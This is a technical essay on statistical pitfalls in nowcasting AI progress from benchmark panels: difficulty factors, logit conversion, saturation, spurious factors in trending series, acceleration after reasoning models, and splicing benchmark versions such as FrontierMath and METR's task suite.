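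*Too Many Factors in Factor Analysis?* (Bond, 1994) describes how, in 1941, J. P. Guilford analysed ten subtests that asked people to distinguish tones differing by 0.5 to 30 cycles per second. He found three factors and accepted them as distinct abilities, although he could not explain them. Later that year G. A. Ferguson showed that tests of different difficulty tend to produce additional factors even when they all measure the same thing. Psychologists call these difficulty factors.

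McDonald (1967), in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*, explains how they arise from curved responses. If we approximate each benchmark's curve by a parabola, the score is

a + bC + cC².

When capability is distributed symmetrically around zero, C and C² are uncorrelated, even though C determines C². A linear analysis therefore treats C² as a second, unrelated factor. The curve flattens on easy benchmarks, where most scores are high, so c is negative there, while on hard benchmarks it bends upwards and c is positive. As a result, the second component contrasts easy benchmarks with hard ones.

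In the three-benchmark example, this effect produces a second principal component even though a single capability determines every score without noise. The first component of the standardized scores at the six dates captures only 91% of the variance, and the second captures 8%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found similar shares on four real benchmarks, 90% for the first component and 7% for the second. Their second component may reflect real differences between models, but its size alone is not evidence of a second ability.

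The effect is much stronger in gains, which the filter uses. The yearly gains on the easy and hard benchmarks have a correlation of −0.63, because progress on one slows as progress on the other speeds up. Across the three series of gains, the first component captures 55% of the variance and the second 41%. A researcher who checked this panel for a second common component would find a large one, although there is only one capability and it grows at a constant pace.

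The second component also has a characteristic shape. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied it in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, using 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. Their statistical method placed members who voted alike close together on a map, and the members of each party formed a horseshoe-shaped curve.

To explain the shape, Diaconis and colleagues assume that members differ only in their position on a left-to-right line. Each bill divides the line at some point, and everyone on one side votes against everyone on the other. The distance between two members is then the share of bills on which they disagree. A benchmark question divides AI models in a similar way if every model above a certain capability solves it and every model below fails.

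They then space the members evenly along the line and compress large distances, since one can usually measure only short distances accurately. If x is a member's position from 0 to 1, the first two components are approximately

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)).

The first component rises along almost the whole line, while the second is highest in the middle and low at both ends, so plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The second component accounts for about a third as much variance as the first, even though the members differ in only one respect.

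If we order AI models by capability instead, the second component rises and then falls as models improve. In the example, it peaks in the third of the six rows. This pattern could easily look like a skill that models gained and later lost.

The usual tests for the number of components do little to screen out difficulty factors. These factors can pass parallel analysis because they come from real relations between scores, so they can exceed what chance would produce. O'Connor, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, similarly warns against using one version of the test on individual questions, since factors can emerge merely because some questions have similar distributions of answers.

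A more useful check is whether the loadings on the second component follow the benchmarks' average scores. McDonald found this pattern in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual reasoning test, and showed that the second factor corresponded to the curvature of the responses. But he warned that easy and difficult tasks may really differ in kind. This seems quite possible for AI, since research mathematics is probably more than a harder version of grade-school arithmetic.

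### Converting scores to logits

Psychologists usually dealt with difficulty factors by choosing a different measure of correlation. *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items* describes the standard choice for right-or-wrong answers, tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly the continuous abilities behind the answers are related. For benchmark scores, the simplest equivalent is to undo the S-shaped curve:

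logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D).

The monthly change in the logit is α times the monthly change in capability, so the loading is constant again and the difficulty drops out. (Models that estimate capability and difficulty jointly use the same curve.) In the example, every benchmark now gains two logits a year. The apparent acceleration and halt disappear, as do the false leading indicators and the second component.

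This also removes the apparent solution to having too few components. If benchmarks have several components in raw scores but only one in logits, there are still too few for smooth principal components to combine.

Moreover, the conversion magnifies noise. With n independent questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). Near the maximum a small change in the score corresponds to a large change in the logit, so the standard error of the logit is approximately

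1/√(np(1 − p)).

The last column of this table gives the error for a 200-question benchmark in months of progress, again assuming a slope of 2 and a gain of one unit a year.

| Score | Standard error of the score, in points | Standard error of the logit | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.8 months |
| 95% | 1.5 | 0.32 | 1.9 months |
| 99% | 0.7 | 0.71 | 4.3 months |

The error variance is about 25 times as large at a score of 99% as at 50%. The conversion therefore fixes the changing loading but makes the noise variance change over time, which also violates covariance stationarity. Weights estimated over the whole sample will be too high for a benchmark that has recently saturated, because they partly reflect the years when it was precise.

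A perfect score has an infinite logit, so a common remedy is to add half a question to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong ones. On a 200-question benchmark with this correction, going from 199 right answers to 200 adds 1.1 logits, or more than six months of progress in the example, while going from 100 to 101 adds 0.02 logits, or about four days.

The upward bias of record scores makes this worse. If ten equally capable models took this 200-question benchmark, the highest score would on average be about one and a half standard errors above their true score. That would overstate their capability by a little over one month of progress if their true score was 50%, and by about four months if it was 95%.

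A 2026 calculation with Epoch AI's public code gives comparable figures for a real benchmark, the very difficult FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% would put a model's ECI at 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, and a score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. The ECI frontier rose by 7.5 points in the first eight months of 2026, so an error of 4 points equals about four months of progress.

This calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy at every level, but in practice they are less noisy near the ends of the curve. If the noise shrank as sampling error does, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 points instead of 4, which is still more than twice the uncertainty at 50%.

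### Ceilings below 100%

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces sampling error but doesn't correct wrong answers in its key. Ho and colleagues point out that such mistakes can make scores level off below 100%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%.

Suppose this is true of the easy benchmark in the example. When capability rises from 2 to 4, the observed score rises from 93.3% to 95.0%. Someone who converted these scores to logits without knowing about the mistakes would estimate that capability rose from 1.32 to 1.47, which would look like less than two months of steady progress instead of two years.

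If we knew the ceiling c and the score g a model would get by guessing, we could use (p − g)/(c − g) in place of p. For a question with four choices, g is 25%. The ceiling is harder to determine, and when p is close to it, a small error in c changes the logit a lot. With g = 0 and a score of 94%, a ceiling of 95% gives a logit of 4.5, but a ceiling of 96% gives 3.9. In the example, that difference corresponds to a little over four months of progress.

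Mistakes of this kind are common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found documented quality problems in 40 of 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and test questions that had leaked into training data. It also describes SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in open-source software. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty tests that rejected working solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether models had seen the relevant software in training. Faulty tests hide progress and exposure in training exaggerates it, so benchmark flaws can bias scores in either direction.

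When models miss only a few questions on a benchmark, those questions may be poor measures of capability even if their answer keys are correct. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) gives the example of a GSM8K question that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong. It is a trick question, probably by accident, and people get it wrong too, so a model that finally answers it correctly has not necessarily become better at mathematics.

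### How many benchmarks are saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* also provides the best available count, rating 29 of 60 text benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, including 14 in the top category. The share is already 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and rises to 55% among those more than five years old, though the increase with age is not statistically significant.

The count depends on the definition of saturation. The study divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to get R, then computes a saturation index, e^(−R²). An index of at least 0.7 counts as high, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors. When calculating the standard error, the study replaces the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results.

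This makes the test much less strict. With 1,000 questions and scores around 90%, a gap of 4.5 points between the first and fifth models counts as high saturation. With the usual standard error, the same gap would be more than three standard errors, so the benchmark would clearly separate the models. Using the actual number of questions kept the ranking of benchmarks similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

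A high index also doesn't always mean that a benchmark has stopped responding to capability gains, which is what matters for a trend. The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can be high when the best models are all stuck at 40%. The researchers call this stagnation when the true ceiling is higher. A stagnant benchmark can still respond strongly to the next advance, because its score curve is close to its steepest at 40%. So fewer than 29 benchmarks may well be on the flat upper part of their curves.

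But AI has improved since the researchers chose their benchmarks, partly from developers' reports published up to November 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered GPQA "clearly saturated", along with many other classic reasoning benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that models were also saturating the task suite of METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. It therefore seems prudent to expect that about half or more of the benchmarks in a well-known panel no longer provide much information about the frontier.

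Epoch AI saw more room for progress on visual and spatial problems, very long tasks, work that is hard to grade, and problems that human experts cannot solve. For example, the best models scored about 40% when asked to match pieces of IKEA furniture to the steps in the instructions. Moving to such tests would keep a panel informative but also change which abilities it measures.

Some common precautions seem to do little to prevent saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private test sets, although only four of the benchmarks were private. Open-ended questions did no better than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer. Benchmarks with more questions also had lower saturation, but partly because the formula gives them smaller standard errors.

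### Dropping or down-weighting saturated series

The obvious response to a benchmark that no longer measures the frontier well is to give it less weight or remove it. In the ECI, Epoch AI gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal. For its separate indices of domains such as mathematics, it requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks, to limit noise in the results.

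The ideal weight for each benchmark is proportional to the precision of its capability estimate. For benchmarks with the same slope and number of questions, that precision is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score, so a benchmark at 97% gets 12% of the weight of one at 50%. In a panel with 20 benchmarks at each level, the saturated ones would add as much information as 2.3 more unsaturated ones and would reduce the standard error by only about 5%.

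Keeping saturated benchmarks with low weights gives a small gain only if their answer keys are correct. If even a few are wrong, these benchmarks pull the trend down, and adding more questions does not help. Dropping them completely therefore seems better.

When a score crosses the saturation threshold, it is better to keep that score, even though it is imprecise, and drop the benchmark from the following month. A rule that discarded all scores above 95% would tend to remove evidence of the fastest progress. For example, if a new model raised the record on a benchmark from 60% to 97%, the rule would delete a jump of three logits.

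Dropping saturated benchmarks leaves only series with short useful histories. With a slope of 2 and steady progress of one unit a year, a benchmark at 50% today was at 5% about 18 months ago, and before that it was too hard to show much. A panel restricted to benchmarks in the middle of their range would therefore have about a year and a half of useful data, enough for only one wave with a period longer than a year.

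Scoring a benchmark differently may sometimes extend its useful life. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored published results from eight benchmarks for AI agents and found that much of their saturation came from reducing each attempt to a pass or a fail. On SWE-bench Verified, neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in the tests. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests, the top ten agents tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human, but their contest scores separate them.

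Hu proposes partial credit based on the logarithm of an agent's performance relative to a fixed reference result. When Hu re-ran Terminal-Bench, models that had tied on passes and failures differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests did not score. Partial credit would help a nowcast more than a new, harder benchmark would, because re-scoring old attempts could recover several years of progress on the same tasks. The method works only for tasks that produce a quantity, such as a contest score or a program's speed, which excludes GPQA's multiple-choice questions.

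## Upward trends and sudden breaks in the pace of progress

Converting benchmark scores to logits removes the ceiling, but the converted scores still rise over time. GDP also rises, which is why economists work with its growth rate. The same approach would work for benchmarks if their average gain stayed roughly constant from year to year, but the average gain at the AI frontier seems to have about doubled in 2024.

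### What a rising series does to the calculation

A steady rise distorts the first step, standardizing the series, because the standardized values depend on when the sample starts and ends. If a score starts at 1 and rises by one point a month, its mean is 12.5 over the first 24 months and 24.5 over the first 48, and its standard deviation doubles from 6.9 to 13.9. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) explain in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* that the population mean of a nonstationary series is undefined and that its sample standard deviation grows without limit as data accumulate.

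Covariances have the same problem, and smooth principal components rely on them heavily. The method treats all pairs of months that are five months apart as measurements of the same covariance. In a rising series, both values in a pair are far below the mean early in the sample and far above it late in the sample, so the product of their deviations is large at both ends and small in the middle. The pairs therefore don't measure a single quantity. A frontier score is the best score so far, so it never falls and cannot return to a mean as a stationary series does.

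### Common patterns in unrelated series

Trending series can also appear to share factors when they are unrelated. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) proves that a few principal components explain nearly all the variation in large panels of nonstationary series, even when the series have no common factor. The usual criteria for choosing the number of factors wrongly indicate that common factors exist, and tests on the residuals often suggest that these factors account for most of the nonstationarity.

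The simplest case is a panel of unrelated random walks, in which every monthly change is random and permanent. The share of variance in component k approaches

6/(kπ)²,

which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Plotted over time, the components are cosine waves. The first completes half a cycle over the sample, the second a full cycle and the third one and a half.

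These waves appear because a random walk consists mostly of long swings, which a few long waves can approximate. Principal component analysis finds these waves because we can build every series from them by varying their sizes and signs, even though the series do not move together.

This false signal is especially misleading for a method that looks for slow trends. In a sample of 47 months, the first seven waves have periods longer than a year and together account for 92% of the variance. A panel of unrelated random walks would therefore seem to contain a strong slow trend.

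Economists have run into this problem with real data. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) describes how Harald Uhlig checked a study that had extracted factors from 245 quarterly macroeconomic series. He generated artificial series that were equally persistent but unrelated to one another. Their factors explained a share of the variance so close to the study's that he at first suspected an error in his code.

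The same problem can also arise when series drift back towards their mean, if they do so slowly relative to the length of the sample. In one such case that Onatski and Wang consider, the first component still explains 38% of the variance. Over 47 months, that case would include series that keep as little as 81% of any deviation from one month to the next, so even moderately persistent series can cause the problem in a short sample. In simulations with 50 series and 50 periods, close to the size of a benchmark panel, the first component's share was typically within about 15% of its theoretical value.

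The problem is worse for smoother series. In *Detecting Spurious Factor Models*, He and Zhang (2023) find that a single component explains 96% of the variance if the monthly *changes* are themselves random walks. They also propose a test that uses the pattern of the largest eigenvalues to distinguish real factors from spurious ones. For US employment in 58 sectors, the test does not reject the hypothesis that the factors are spurious, even though the first component explains about 90% of the variance. For US bond returns, it finds strong evidence against the spurious model they considered.

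Their test would be hard to use on benchmark levels, because frontier scores also share an upward drift. That drift is a real common factor, but it shows only that scores have risen. Subtracting a straight line from each series does not solve the problem. If the series were random walks, the first component would still explain 15/(2π)², or 38%, of the variance after this subtraction, and the first three together would explain 66%.

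Neuroscientists call a related problem phantom oscillations, after Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's paper, explains that when signals change smoothly or are shifted in time relative to one another, their principal components tend to look like waves even if the signals do not oscillate. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) adds that each component has its own frequency, and that components with lower frequencies explain more variance.

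Raw benchmark scores are shifted in time in this way because scores on harder benchmarks rise later. They are therefore likely to produce wavelike components, even though progress doesn't repeatedly speed up and slow down on any single benchmark. This is another reason to convert scores to logits before calculating gains.

### Working with gains

The standard way to remove a trend is to take differences, replacing each score with its change from the previous month. This turns unrelated random walks into unrelated noise, in which no component dominates. Onatski and Wang advise researchers to always compare an analysis of levels with one of differences. If a factor dominates the levels but vanishes from the differences, it was probably spurious.

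Differencing also changes the target from how capable the best models are to how fast their capability is growing, which suits a nowcast of the pace of progress. Adding up the estimated gains recovers the level, except for its starting value, but it also adds up their errors.

The drawback is extra noise. Differencing multiplies the variance of a wave of frequency θ by 4 sin²(θ/2), which is 4 for a two-month wave and 0.27 for a twelve-month one. It therefore raises the variance of the fastest movements about fifteenfold relative to those at the edge of the slow component.

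Gains are stationary only if their average pace stays the same. If it changes, we could difference the data again, as Giovannelli and colleagues did with consumer prices, but we would then be estimating the acceleration of capability. If monthly gains are unrelated to each other, the changes in those gains from one month to the next contain almost no slow movement to extract.

Differencing doesn't rule out spurious factors either. In series that switch between two states at random, unrelated times, Onatski and Wang find much the same false components as in other persistent series. Benchmark gains could behave like this if developers concentrated on one skill for a year or two and then on another.

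Hamilton and colleagues propose a different transformation that doesn't require deciding which series to difference. They regress each series on its own values from at least h months earlier and compute principal components of the forecast errors. These errors are stationary for many kinds of trend, even if the researcher doesn't know which kind is present. For monthly data, they suggest h = 24 and twelve past values.

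One attraction of a long horizon is that single months dominate the errors less. In one example, nine shocks in ten are small and the rest are typically five times as large, rather like months without a major release and months with one. One-month errors exceed four standard deviations 1.4% of the time, and two-year errors only 0.005%.

But the two-year version works well with about 50 years of data. With 47 months, only twelve have enough history behind them, fewer than the regression's thirteen coefficients. Hamilton and colleagues recommend shorter horizons for short samples. If monthly gains are unrelated to one another, the twelve-month error is roughly the gain over the past year minus its usual size, which amounts to a trailing average of monthly gains centred five and a half months ago. A one-month error is close to an ordinary month-to-month difference.

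### Recovering the level from differences

Some economists want the common factor in levels, for example to study whether GDP and consumption share a permanent trend. Bai and Ng's PANIC (2004), short for Panel Analysis of Nonstationarity in Idiosyncratic and Common components, does this by starting from differences. Suppose that

x(i,t) = a(i) + b(i)t + λ(i)F(t) + e(i,t),

where both the factor F and the idiosyncratic component e may wander like random walks. The monthly changes are

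Δx(i,t) = b(i) + λ(i)ΔF(t) + Δe(i,t),

where Δ means the change from the previous month. As Hamilton and colleagues describe, the method applies principal components to the changes and adds up the estimated factor over time. One can then test separately whether F and each e are stationary.

PANIC's most useful feature for benchmarks is that it allows individual series to drift permanently away from the common trend. For example, a company might train its models heavily for one test, and scores on that test would then stay high relative to the others. But the method requires constant loadings, which are plausible only for logits of unsaturated benchmarks. It also assumes that changes are stationary, which a lasting change of pace would violate, and it needs many series and many months of data.

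Errors in the monthly gains also accumulate. In the earlier example of 40 benchmarks, noise puts the average monthly gain off by about half a point. After 46 months, the estimated level is typically off by 3.2 points, unless later errors cancel earlier ones, as they would if the noise came only from testing.

Barigozzi, Lippi and Luciani (2021) also estimate the loadings from differences, but apply them to the levels after removing a trend from each series. A weighted average of levels is the running total of the weighted average of changes, so the two methods should give similar results on a complete panel with the same weights. They mainly differ in the trend they remove.

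Removing a trend causes a problem when the pace of progress changes. Suppose capability rises by 6 points a year for two years and then by 14 points a year for two years. A straight line through the endpoints rises by 10 points a year, so capability is 8 points below the line at the midpoint. The detrended series falls for two years and then rises for two, even though capability rose throughout. We would have to add the line back to get a usable capability index.

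Neither method would give us the slow trend anyway. The common factor they estimate includes any jumps, so we would still have to filter it over time.

### Loadings that drift

Constant loadings are an idealization even in economics. Bates, Plagborg-Møller, Stock and Watson (2013) showed that principal components can recover the factors even when the loadings are less stable than earlier theory had allowed. In their simulations, drifting loadings did little harm to the estimates of the factors but more harm to the estimate of how many factors there were.

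Unrelated drifts in the loadings mostly cancel when we average many benchmarks. Suppose 40 benchmarks start with a loading of one, and each loading then drifts independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average loading has a standard deviation of 0.08, so an average of the benchmarks would misstate the factor's movements by about 8%. If all 40 loadings fell by half together, the average would understate every movement by half, however many benchmarks we added.

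Benchmark loadings are likely to drift together. Ceilings shrink them all, and a new training method may raise the loadings of every benchmark with automatically checkable answers. So relying on the reassuring results from economics would be unwise here.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI first tested for a change of pace with data on 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines, joined at a point, to the 17 models that had set records on the ECI. In the best fit, progress sped up in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date was March 2023 to August 2024.

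Because the lines had to meet, this model could not represent a sudden jump in the level of capability. If reasoning models brought such a jump in September 2024, a bent line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the new level. The April date is therefore probably too early.

Epoch AI's April 2026 report allowed for a jump and compared eight curves: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with a possible break, and five curves that steepen over time. To score a curve, Epoch AI fitted it to data up to some date, measured its prediction errors on the next six months of data, then repeated the process with one more observation.

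Epoch AI compared a single line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five steepening curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The first three measures had clearly accelerated relative to a single line from 2023 onwards. The two separate lines predicted those three best overall, with reasoning models showing both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. Epoch AI did not allow the five curves to bend downwards, which left fewer ways for the comparison to detect a slowdown.

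WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted it best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break may have gone undetected.

The three measures that accelerated mostly test mathematics and programming. Companies have targeted both, and both are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that the speed-up may be less general than it looks. This is a serious limitation, because a broad panel is supposed to measure progress across many skills.

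Its estimate from September 2026 puts progress at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When o1-mini was released in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The comparison is largely between two periods. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so the two groups overlap for less than six months. Other things changed at about the same time, including how much computing power models used to answer questions. The old pace also depends on the starting point. The non-reasoning line begins with GPT-4, which scored about 3 points above it. For the next year, no model beat GPT-4 by more than 0.3 points. The earlier analysis included older models and found a pace of 8.3 instead of 6.

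Progress probably accelerated substantially in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, but the size and timing of the acceleration are uncertain. It would have been hard to see in monthly data, because the average monthly gain rose by about 0.7 points, while monthly gains in the ECI record from April 2023 to August 2026 have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

### A sudden change seen through a one-year filter

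An ideal filter with a twelve-month cut-off cannot reproduce a sudden change of pace, because a sharp step contains both slow and fast waves and the filter removes the fast ones. The table below shows the filter's output for a noiseless series whose pace jumps from 6 to 14 points a year. Month 0 is the first month at the new pace. The last column assumes that an analyst has data up to the given month and fills all later months with the old average.

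| Month | Actual pace | Filter with later data | Filter at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| −3 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| −1 | 6 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 14 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 14 | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 14 | 14.7 | 11.4 |
| 12 | 14 | 13.6 | 10.3 |

When the filter uses later data, it spreads the change over about seven months and starts the rise before the break. It also adds a small dip before the change and an overshoot after it. Someone who dated the break from the filtered series could easily credit the acceleration to a model released three months before it began.

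The estimate made at the time rises at most about two-thirds of the way to the new pace, then gradually falls as the filter's negative weights reach the first months after the change. In practice, the analyst would gradually raise the average used for the missing months, which would slowly improve the estimate.

A one-off jump in the level can look like a surge in pace followed by a sharp slowdown. If we add a gain of 4.7 points in month 0 and keep the underlying pace at 14 points a year throughout, the filter with later data gives a pace of about 21 points a year in months 1 and 2 and less than 15 in month 6.

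### Weights from before the break

Smooth principal components would add another source of error, because their weights come from past relations between benchmarks. Suppose all benchmarks used to gain 6 points a year, and then mathematics benchmarks speed up to 14 while the rest stay at 6. Before the break, any weights that sum to one would have given the right pace, so the data could not be used to determine how much weight mathematics should have in the trend. After the break, an index with 80% of its weight on mathematics rises 12.4 points a year, and one with 20% rises 7.6. The method would have set those weights according to which benchmarks used to be smoother or less noisy, which has little to do with how much each skill matters.

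Negative weights can hide an acceleration completely. In an earlier example, the method subtracted series D from series C to cancel a fast movement that they shared. If a new training method later speeds up both series by the same amount, the subtraction removes the whole acceleration. The resulting series would remain smooth, so the analyst could not detect the mistake by looking at it.

Re-estimating the weights on data from after the break would avoid these errors if there were enough data, but the 27 months from September 2024 to November 2026 contain only two waves with periods longer than a year. Keeping the older months and subtracting separate averages before and after the break would make the gains closer to stationary. But that requires knowing when the pace changed, and Epoch AI's interval for the date was 17 months wide even with more than a year of later data.

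## Benchmarks that change version or are replaced

A benchmark series can also jump because the test changed. Developers correct faulty questions, add new ones, let models use more computing power, and publish successors under similar names. Any of these can move a score as much as months of real progress would.

### Four kinds of change

On 11 May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In the month between, people using the scores did not know how far off they were.

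Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank similarly on the two versions of FrontierMath but score higher on the new one. On Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 52.4% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) to 87.7% on the corrected problems, according to oracore.dev's *18 AI benchmarks now rank GPT-5.5, Claude, Gemini*. On Tier 4, the standard GPT-5.5 went from 35.4% to about 75%, the latter figure from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's table seems comparable with Epoch AI's tests, since the table's scores for GPT-5.4 Pro match the 50% and 38% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

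The errors had put an unnoticed limit on scores. Only 172 of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%, needed no correction. If no model could get credit for the others, a model that solves 87.7% of sound problems would have scored 50% on the old version, close to the 52.4% that GPT-5.5 Pro got. GPT-5.5 Pro had already solved most of the solvable problems when it appeared to have about half the test left. Joining the two versions without adjustment would add 1.9 logits in June for the same model, which equals eleven months of progress in the earlier example, where steady progress adds two logits a year.

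METR has changed the set of tasks it uses to estimate time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the move to version 1.1 on 29 January 2026, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Because estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and accepts that this slightly changes what the time horizon measures.

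At the same time, METR replaced the software that runs the models. To separate the two effects, it ran some models on the old tasks with the new software. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | 320 |

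Switching to the new software lowered the estimate for o3 by 17%, and the new tasks then raised it by 55%. Some of this is noise, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its prompts suited them.

Set-up changes are often less well documented. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five version numbers in ten weeks. The first, on 13 November 2025, raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens. Epoch AI re-ran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so comparisons with older models mix the effect of better models with that of a higher token limit. Differences between testers can be larger still. A comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini gave one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%, while Epoch AI measured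 11%. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used better tools, more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

The last kind of change is a successor with a similar name. SWE-Bench Pro, from September 2025, sets the same kind of task as SWE-bench Verified, from August 2024, but is harder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.5% on Verified, in the comparison that oracore.dev describes, and 64.3% on Pro, in OpenAI's table. Part of the 19-point gap may come from the different testers. Benchmarks that share a name can also differ much more than these two do. Epoch AI's *AI in math* announces FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 mathematical problems released on 1 September 2026. Nobody had solved any of them as of August, so joining its scores to those from FrontierMath's other tiers would make little sense.

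### Splicing two versions

If some models have scores on both versions, we can use those scores to convert from one version to the other. Suppose one model scores 60% on the old version and 45% on the new one. A later model has a score only on the new version, 70%. There are three simple ways to estimate its score on the old one.

| Method | Calculation | Old-version equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Add the gap | 70 + (60 − 45) | 85% |
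| Scale | 70 × 60/45 | 93% |
| Shift the logit | 0.85 + (0.41 + 0.20) = 1.45 | 81% |

If the later model had scored 90%, the first two methods would give impossible scores of 105% and 120%, and the third would give 94%.

Each method is exactly right for one kind of change, so it helps to know what the developer changed before choosing a formula. Adding the gap works if the developer replaced some questions that every model solved with questions that none can solve. Scaling works if the only difference is that one version contains more unanswerable questions, which is roughly what happened with FrontierMath. Shifting the logit works if the new questions are harder but the score curve has the same slope α.

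The equivalent score also depends on the slope of each version, which is easy to overlook. In the example, the later model is 1.05 logits ahead of the earlier one on the new version. If the old version's slope is twice as large, the later model would be 2.1 logits ahead on the old version, and its equivalent score would be 92%. If the old slope is half as large, the equivalent score is 72%. We can't determine the old slope from a single model scored on both versions, but we could from two if they differ enough in capability and the noise is small.

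Splicing two versions of a benchmark through a single model can produce a large error, as METR's figures show. The later of the two GPT-4 models has a time horizon of 8.5 minutes on the old benchmark and 3.6 on the new one. Using that ratio to convert GPT-5's new estimate of 214 minutes gives 505 minutes on the old scale, but METR had measured 138. At the old doubling time of 165 days, the error equals about ten months of progress.

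### How errors accumulate

A benchmark series long enough to show a trend would probably need several splices. Suppose developers replace a test each time the best model reaches 60%, and that model scores 45% on the replacement. The table converts a score of 60% on the newest version to the original version's scale.

| Number of replacements | Add the gap | Scale | Shift the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
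| 1 | 75% | 80% | 73% |
| 2 | 90% | 107% | 83% |
| 3 | 105% | 142% | 90% |

The methods differ by 7 points after one replacement and by 52 after three.

Shifting the logit keeps scores between 0 and 100%, but it can still distort the trend. If each new version covers a wider range of difficulty, its slope will be lower. If each slope is 20% lower than the one before, then after three replacements the same gain in capability adds only 51% as many logits as it did at the start. The spliced series would show progress slowing by about half even though capability had grown at a constant rate.

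Sampling noise does less harm. If one model takes 200 questions on each version and scores about 50% on both, the estimated shift has a standard error of 0.2 logits, or 1.2 months of progress in the running example. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error after four splices is 2.4 months. With five shared models at each splice, it would be about one month, as long as none of the models is unusually strong on one version.

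Splicing through the record-holder adds a bias in the same direction each time. Record scores tend to be inflated by luck, so the new version looks harder than it is, and every later model gets an equivalent score that is too high. If the record-holder is the best of ten equally capable models, the bias is about 1.3 months per splice, or about five months after four splices. Splicing through all the shared models avoids most of this bias, as does rerunning the record-holder on the old version.

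### Chain-linking and equating

Statistical offices have a similar problem with price indices, because people stop buying some products and start buying others. They usually solve it by chain-linking. They measure the price change up to a certain month with the old basket of goods and the change after it with the new basket, then multiply the two. If the index stands at 110 when the basket changes and the new basket then becomes 2% more expensive, the index rises to 112.2. The index uses only changes within each basket, so it isn't affected if the new basket costs more than the old one.

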